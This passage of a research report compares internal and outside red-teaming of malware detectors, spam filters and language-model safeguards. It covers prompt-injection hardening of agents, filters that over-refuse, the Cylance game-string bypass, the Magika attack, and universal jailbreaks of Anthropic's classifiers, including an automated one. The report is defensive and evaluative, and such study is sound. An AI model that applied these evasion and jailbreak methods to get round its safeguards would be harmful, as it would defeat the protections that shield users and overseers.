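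McFadden and colleagues found that the effect of training on the learned attacker's apps on detection performance varied by detector and by when they measured it. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. In the first month, the training lowered the average score from 80.4 to 74.8, though one detector lost 18 points and another gained slightly. Averaged over three years, the hardened detectors scored a little higher than the originals (29.5 compared with 26.7), perhaps because training on the altered apps helped them detect some new malware. Both three-year scores are poor, and a developer who updates the detector every month would care more about the early loss.

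Training on attacks can also do no visible harm to a detector's performance on ordinary files. The malware detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on AIMED's files became slightly more accurate on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found little loss when they altered only their newest malware for training. Altering the older malware as well lowered attack success from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it cut the detection of ordinary malware by 32–44% and made training use almost 77 times the resources.

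Imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of 97 such tasks in AgentDojo before any hardening and 49.48% afterward, a loss of 12 tasks. Llama-8B fell from 40.21% to 15.46% under the same training. This may be part of why imitation training looked safer than reinforcement learning on the same injections in the earlier table, since an agent that often gives up is also less likely to finish the attacker's task.

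*PIPETTE* suggests that the agents had learned to stop whenever a document contained something that sounded like an order. Reinforcement learning did less damage on Qwen3-4B, but its reward doesn't distinguish between two mistakes. An agent that ignores the injection and then quits early gets 0, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker.

Their remedy is to judge each word the agent writes. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The system can therefore ask how likely the agent would be to write a given word y after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and how likely after a note telling it to obey:

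word reward = log (P(y | note to ignore) / P(y | note to obey))

If a word has a probability of 0.6 after the first note and 0.2 after the second, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Words that serve the attacker have negative rewards. The agent also learns to check, before each action, whether the material contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's goal.

With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the ordinary tasks (64.95%), up from 60. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but it makes a loss like the earlier one unlikely. Qwen3.6-27B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 93.81% to 92.78%. Under attack from the stronger search, however, it completed the user's task in 90% of cases, down from 97.5%.

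### Flagging the harmless

A filter in front of the agent can make a similar mistake. If the attacks in its training data often contain the word "ignore", the filter may flag an email that says "ignore my last message, the meeting is at three". The developers of PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, designed it to reduce this problem, which they called "overdefense" in the title of their 2025 paper.

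In the tests for *PIPETTE*, Qwen3-4B completed 63.92% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard in front of it, slightly more than without it. Nasr and colleagues' agent, which used a different model, completed 39% with PIGuard and 74% with no defence. How much a filter affects ordinary tasks evidently depends on the system around it and perhaps on its settings. If a benchmark contains few harmless sentences that look like orders, a good score on it is weak evidence that the filter avoids overdefense. A developer can check for overdefense by collecting harmless messages full of such sentences and counting how many messages the filter flags.

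Even a correct flag can keep an agent from finishing the user's task. When the filters in this test found an injection, they threw away the whole document, including whatever the user needed from it. Under attack, Qwen3-4B finished 44.48% of users' tasks with no defence and 33.76% with PIGuard. PromptGuard, another filter, stopped every injection of one simple kind, but the agent then finished only 19.52% of the tasks. Removing only the suspicious passage would preserve more of what the user needs, if the filter could reliably find where the passage begins and ends.

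### A filter that added words can't fool

Some defences rule out a whole kind of attack in advance, so they don't depend on whether training on one attack stops others. In the invented example from the developers' case, adding the words "meeting" (−0.8) and "agenda" (−0.7) lowered the score of the spam message "Prize transfer" from 3.5 to 2.0, below the filter's threshold of 2.5.

Suppose the designer sets both negative weights to zero. "Prize transfer meeting agenda" now scores 3.5, so the filter flags it. Adding more harmless words won't help the spammer, because no word can lower the score any longer. But an honest secretary may write, "The agenda for Friday's meeting includes the transfer of the prize money." This message contains the same four words, so the filter has to give it the same score. It also goes from 2.0 to 3.5, and the filter flags it.

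The repaired filter is a monotonic classifier, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. If x and x′ are the features before and after the attack, and xᵢ′ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then

score(x′) − score(x) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) ≥ 0

because no weight wᵢ is negative and no feature has gone down. The inequality covers every possible addition, including those nobody has thought of. No amount of training on examples gives a guarantee like this.

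Letting legitimate messages through again means missing some spam. Take the ten spam messages from the earlier example, with scores from 2.6 to 5.0, and assume that "meeting" and "agenda" were the only words with negative weights. To let the secretary's message through, the designer has to raise the threshold to 3.5, so spam that scores below 3.5 also gets through.

| Filter | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, both words added |
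| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, threshold 2.5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Monotonic, threshold 3.5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

If a share q of spammers add both words, the original filter catches 10 − 7q messages out of ten on average. The monotonic filter catches five, so it is the better choice only if the designer expects q to be above 5/7, or about 71%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover removal, so writing "pr1ze" for "prize" still takes 2.0 points off the score. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes several works that assume malware authors can only add features, and notes that this assumption is less clear for detectors that watch a program run. Malware that recognises a test machine can hold back its bad behaviour.

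The assumption suits some Android attacks better. The attackers that McFadden and colleagues studied only add code from harmless apps, and the detectors' features mostly record whether something is present. A monotonic detector built on such features would still flag any app it had flagged before, even after the additions that raised the attackers' success to 91.3%. Many Windows features work differently. Adding a block of zeros to a program lowers the share of every other byte value, so some features fall even though the attacker removed nothing.

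*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops the monotonic approach for malware. Like the spam filter, such a detector must ignore evidence of harmlessness that an attacker could imitate, and a developer would want to measure how this affects false alarms on real files.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varied the number of strategies in the training attacks while keeping everything else the same. A developer could do this with a single detector by preparing several training sets, each with, say, 4,000 altered malicious files that had passed a sandbox test. One set would contain 4,000 variations on a single strategy, another 1,000 variations on each of four, and another 250 on each of 16. A control set would contain 4,000 extra unaltered malicious files. Every set would also include harmless files edited with the same tools, so that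 the detector could not use the tools' traces to identify malicious files.

The developer would train several copies of the detector on each set, because results vary between runs, and adjust every copy to the same false positive rate. A separate team that had not seen the training attacks would then develop new attacks against each copy, with the same time and computing power, using strategies and tools absent from all the sets. The ordinary test files should include harmless ones that are hard to classify, such as installers that look like malware.

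The number of test cases also matters. Detecting a difference between success rates of 47.5% and 27.5% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, takes about 90 independent cases per group. Detecting a difference between 30% and 20% takes about 290. Testing that many cases with adaptive attacks requires a lot of computation. *PIPETTE* used only 40 cases because it calculated that running both of its searches on 420 could take 209,160 runs for each defended agent.

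If the new attacks succeeded steadily less often as the number of strategies rose, developers should reward their red teams for finding new strategies instead of counting successes. If all the altered sets helped equally, the amount of training data would matter more than its variety. If the altered files did no better than the control set, retraining would have fixed only the weaknesses the developer already knew about.

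## What outside attackers found after developers had tested

Outsiders have attacked several detectors that developers had already tested or considered ready for use, and in every case below at least one attacker evaded the detector. That alone doesn't show that independent testing is better than self-attack, because the comparison also depends on what the developer had tried first, how much time and access the attackers had, and whether the developer's own staff could have found the same weakness.

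### Microsoft's malware contest

In 2020, Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI held a contest in two rounds. In the first, teams submitted detectors for Windows malware. Each detector had to answer within five seconds and flag at least 90% of malicious files and at most 1% of harmless ones, on test files the teams had never seen. In the second round, attackers received 50 malicious files and tried to alter them so that the detectors would classify them as harmless. The attackers saw only a yes-or-no verdict. The organisers ran the files that evaded detection to check that they still behaved as before.

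Three detectors qualified, including a baseline the organisers built on Ember's public data. PEberus, from a group at the Technical University of Braunschweig, won. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues explain in *Against All Odds* (2020) that they first worked out where an attacker could change a Windows file and how the attacker would search for changes that worked, then built defences against each kind of attack. Some defences looked for material hidden in parts of a file that the program never uses. Several models judged the file from different features, one of them monotonic, like the repaired spam filter in the previous section. Another defence compared each new file with files PEberus had already flagged, to catch attackers who made one small change after another. PEberus flagged a file if any of these parts did.

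Five attackers took part. The table shows the share of all their working files that evaded each detector, and how the most successful team did.

| Detector | Evasion rate, all attackers | Best team's evasive files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEberus | 23% | 50 of 50 |
| needforspeed | 58% | 50 of 50 |
| Organisers' baseline | 94% | 50 of 50 |

PEberus was much better than the other two against a mixed group of attackers, but no better against the strongest one. The analysis beforehand helped against the attacks it covered. One attacker used an automatic search to pad files with harmless material, and none of those files got past PEberus. Another added self-made digital signatures, which worked for 18% of files.

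The team that succeeded with all 50 files disguised the malicious code and hid it inside another program. Malware writers have used this kind of concealment for years. PEberus could not detect the hidden code because it relied on static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The five-second limit had led Quiring and colleagues to leave out methods that run the file. An internal team could certainly have found this attack, and the designers probably didn't need a test to expect it, but they had no fix that fitted the rules.

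The winning attackers had also built needforspeed, the detector that came second. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) report that before submitting it, they tested it on 594 files that had evaded all three detectors in the previous year's contest. They had kept these files out of training. The detector caught 88.91% of them, which they considered a very good result. In the second round, they attacked it using what they knew about its features and got all 50 files through.

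This is probably the contest's clearest evidence about self-attack. The designers found the weakness themselves, but only after they had submitted the detector and the rules gave them a reason to look. Before that, they had run a static test with last year's attacks. The critics' objection to static tests fits this case well, but it concerns how the developers tested, which they could have corrected without outsiders.

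Ceschin and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by adding the 594 old files to the training data. The retrained detector caught all of their new attacks, but it also flagged 78.54% of harmless Windows programs, up from 0.1%, so the contest would have rejected it.

The team needed 741 queries to get all 50 files past all three detectors, or about five per evasion. The second-placed team achieved 47 of the 150 possible evasions. The winners' files also evaded some commercial products, which nobody in the contest had targeted. Ceschin and colleagues looked at five products advertised as using machine learning. Three missed the altered file that affected antivirus detection least overall, and four missed the one that affected it most.

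### Cylance and the video game

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, BlackBerry's antivirus product, which relied heavily on a neural network. In their account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, they studied the product's engine and model and noticed a strong bias in favour of one video game. When they added text associated with the game to a malicious file, its score changed so much that the product let it through. They report that this worked for all top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

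The researchers had the same access as a determined customer. In *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one of them told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week in total. They did not warn Cylance first because they didn't consider the problem a software vulnerability.

BlackBerry (2019) gave a milder account, denying that the bypass was universal and saying it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an entry in a public record of software flaws, reports a success rate of about 85% for the researchers and 50% in the company's internal testing. The two sides may have used different files or defined success differently. According to the entry, the gap makes little difference because an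 attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Cylance released a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw. The entry says the patch should stop the published attack, but it expects the remaining features to leave plenty of room for other attacks. This prediction is based on experience with other neural networks, not on a test of the patched product.

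BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an outside test laboratory, to examine the new version, and announced the outcome in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). Because the company requested the test, this report counts it as second-party testing. A test of whether one bypass still works also can't show whether similar ones would.

None of these accounts describes how Cylance had attacked its model before release, so outsiders can't tell whether its testers missed the weakness or never looked for it. An internal team could very likely have found it. Adding unused material to a file was already a well-known attack, and in 2018 Anderson and colleagues had published a tool that did this. According to SC Media, the bias came from Cylance's own programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of approved programs, perhaps to stop false alarms. Insiders could have checked that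 list and asked what else would now pass, whereas the outsiders had to work backwards from the product's behaviour. But people seldom attack a repair that has just solved their problem, which is presumably how the programmers saw this change.

### Google's attack on Magika

The attack on Magika, Gmail's file-type model, and its later repair involved both inside and outside testing. The published model's developers had measured its accuracy on ordinary files, and Google reported that it sent 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents. Gmail adopted it for its accuracy, even though the developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attack and had invited others to attack it.

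People at Google therefore already knew about the weakness. Nasr and colleagues measured how it affected a product that depended on the model. They were outside Gmail's security team, but two of them worked at Google DeepMind and specialised in attacks, and their co-authors at Google included Yanick Fratantonio, the first author of the paper that introduced Magika. Engineers responsible for Gmail gave permission for the test and helped to install the repair.

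The researchers, however, had no more access than an outsider would. Google had published Magika with all its parameters, and they could confirm that Gmail's version behaved the same way by sending a few files through Gmail. A capable outsider could therefore have found the same weakness, though only people able to get Gmail changed could have fixed it.

The success rates before and after the repair come from attackers with different access. Before the repair, an attacker who had the exact parameters of the model in use succeeded 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes. After it, an attacker who had to practise on substitutes, without the secret key that now scrambles the model's input, succeeded 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. Part of the improvement comes from no longer publishing the model that Gmail runs. When the researchers made only that change, by retraining Magika from a different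 random starting point, an attacker with one substitute succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the model itself.

That protection didn't last, because an attacker who trained many substitutes came close to the original success rate. Several other repairs failed in much the same way, so the researchers turned to the key. They tested it against a simulated attacker with 512 substitutes. The 20% is a developer's figure, since the same team designed and measured the repair. However, the team has a long record of breaking defences and had just rejected several of its own ideas on the evidence.

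### Anthropic's classifiers, from bounty to public challenge

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse have had more published rounds of testing than most detectors. Before any outsider attacked the first version, Anthropic had used a language model to generate attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks and trained the classifiers on the results.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took part actively. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Rewards went up to $15,000 per report and totaled $95,000. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions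 in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic reported that a later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, but the bounty hunters never attacked that version. Anthropic tested it with automated jailbreaks instead, and it blocked more than 95% of them. The 4,720 hours are therefore evidence of the prototype's strength, not that of the version with the 0.38-point increase.

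One report in the bounty did seem to answer everything. Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful reply, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag. An internal team could have caught this by testing the system end to end. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend such tests, because even a perfect classifier is no use if the software doesn't block what it flags.

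A public challenge followed in February 2025. According to an online summary of the project, 339 active participants made more than 300,000 attempts. The safeguards held for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, and one of them had a true universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports more than 3,700 hours of human effort behind that universal jailbreak.

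The public succeeded where the paid testers had not, but the two results don't conflict. By the 3/n rule from the critics' case, no success in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours, and the public's rate was about one per 3,700. The larger crowd may have been luckier. The prototype's 44% refusal rate could also explain why the paid testers didn't break it.

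### The 2026 successor

Further testing after the first version found two kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. The other gets the model to disguise its reply so that a filter that sees only the reply can't tell what it means. Anthropic had foreseen the second kind, and *Constitutional Classifiers* describes training the input filter to block requests for replies that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. Attackers got through anyway, so the developers had overestimated this defence.

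The repair was a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. Cunningham and colleagues built two versions of this design that use less compute and paid outsiders to attack all three. They counted a break as serious when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
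| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest system needs about 1% extra computing, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

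The gain in strength is less certain because there were so few breaks. If the newest system were no stronger than the previous design, and breaks came at random, a split at least this favourable to the newest system would still occur about 15% of the time. For the two systems in the bottom rows, the same calculation gives about 50%. The newest system also refuses slightly more real traffic than the one in the row above, which may have helped it resist attacks.

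Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems, raising the top reward to $35,000, giving attackers practice questions with the marking scheme, and replacing four of the eight questions. Better-paid and better-informed attackers should waste fewer attempts, so the table may understate how much the safeguards improved.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. More attempts by the same sort of bounty hunters might not have found them. The newest system had about 1,700 hours of testing, and neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary reports a universal jailbreak against it.

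### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute has attacked the safeguards of leading AI companies for about two years, and says it has found jailbreaks for every model it tested. It works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the UK institute's arrangement with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and says both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Such testers are more independent than hired ones because they choose their own attacks, but unlike attackers with no ties to the company, they need its help to test the safeguards in depth.

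In February 2026 the institute published results from an automated attack that needed no feedback except whether a safeguard had blocked each attempt. Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, this was the first fully automated attack of its kind to beat Constitutional Classifiers, and that it would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in the bounty. OpenAI confirmed that, to its knowledge, this was the first automated attack to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

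The institute scored the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the average score on harmful questions not used to develop the jailbreak rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the testers added ordinary prompting. Developing the jailbreak took 660,000 queries and about $330. Against OpenAI's classifier, the score was 75.6%, and development took 800,000 queries and about $210.

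Those prices leave out the months the institute spent inventing the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. OpenAI had also agreed not to ban the testers' accounts, whereas an ordinary customer who set off so many alarms would probably have lost access. The institute also points out that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. That aim relies on skilled attackers not sharing their tools. The institute withheld its code and parts of the method to reduce the risk of less skilled attackers using them.

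The companies had the resources to find this attack themselves. They could query their own classifiers without limit and read the scores, which the institute's attack had to do without, but they apparently hadn't thought of the attack. This is the best case in the record for outside testing, because what the companies lacked was original research rather than effort, access or honesty. They resemble the critics' hypothetical developer, who tried 20 strategies many times over and never thought of the 21st. The institute shared its results before publication, and both companies have since developed measures against the attack.

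### What the published record leaves out

All these cases became public because someone found a weakness. A researcher who spends a week on an antivirus product and finds nothing seldom writes it up, and a journal or conference would probably not publish the result. Companies also rarely disclose flaws they fix before release. Both omissions make outsiders look better at finding weaknesses, compared with internal teams, than they are.

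The effect can be large enough to make the record useless for judging a developer. Suppose two companies each build a detector with 100 weaknesses.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found and fixed in-house, never published | 90 | 10 |
| Left at release | 10 | 90 |
| Found by outsiders and published | 5 | 5 |

The public sees only five embarrassing reports about each company. Only the companies know that Company A's testers did nine times as well as Company B's. Outsiders would probably have had to work harder to find five weaknesses in A's detector, so the hours they spent, if published, would be a clue to the difference.

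Some omissions instead hide outsiders' successes. Criminals who find a way past a detector have good reason to keep it secret, and government testers report many findings only to the company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the UK institute says that his team found and helped fix several attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, and that outsiders have trouble following the subject because the published findings point to different conclusions. Nobody knows the net effect of all these omissions, so it would be a mistake to assume that the record overrates outsiders.

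Contests have less of this problem because the organisers can count everyone who tried. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for language models, held at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning with models that are now long out of date. Teams gave a chatbot a secret and built defences to stop it from revealing the secret to other teams. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot too unhelpful and accepted 44 others, all of which attackers broke at least once.

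The organisers also published all 137,063 attack conversations, of which only 5,461 (4%) succeeded. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 30 never extracted a secret. The 4% success rate alone would suggest that the defences worked rather well, even though the winners' accounts make them look trivial to beat. Later attacks also beat published defences, as the critics' case showed, but usually without such a full record of the failed attempts.

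### What would make the comparison fair

Comparing internal and outside testers would require both to attack the same frozen version of a detector without seeing each other's results. The overlap between their findings would then help estimate how much both had missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

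Let a be the number of weaknesses that the internal team found, b the number that the outsiders found, and c the number that both found. If the outsiders' findings are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, then the internal team found about c/b of the total, and

estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose that the internal team found 40 weaknesses and the outsiders found 20.

| Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
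| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 50 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | 144 |

The outsiders reported 20 weaknesses in each case. In the first, the internal team already knew about 80% of them and had probably found most of the classifier's weaknesses. In the second, the team knew about only 20% of them, and most of the classifier's weaknesses remain unknown to everyone.

The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller. The teams also need a rule for what counts as one weakness, since a thousand rewordings of a single trick should count once. The method also can't account for kinds of attack that neither team could have invented, like the institute's automated one before 2026. Even so, a rough estimate with known faults would be better than a list of published breaks.

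To allow such a comparison, a developer would have to disclose more than its successes:

- the exact version that both teams attacked, with its threshold and false positive rate
- the internal team's log of attacks tried, hours, queries and findings, which it would lodge with a third party before the outsiders start
- the same figures for every outside tester, including those who found nothing
- which outside findings were already in the internal log, and whether the developer had tried to fix them or had accepted the risk
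- the result of a fresh attack on the repaired version, at the same false positive rate

The second-to-last item would distinguish three situations that look the same to the public. Cylance's testers may never have thought of adding text to a file, they may have tried it and missed the effect, or they may have known about it and released the product anyway. A customer would want to respond differently to each.

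Anthropic has come closest to publishing a comparison of what its own testers and outside attackers found. It reported attempts, breaks and refusal rates for four systems, including one that outside experts defeated, but it did not list what its own team had found in each system before the bounty hunters began. Such a list need not help attackers, because the comparison requires only the number of weaknesses and the matches between the two logs. An embedded tester with access to the developer's records could match them without publishing any attacks.
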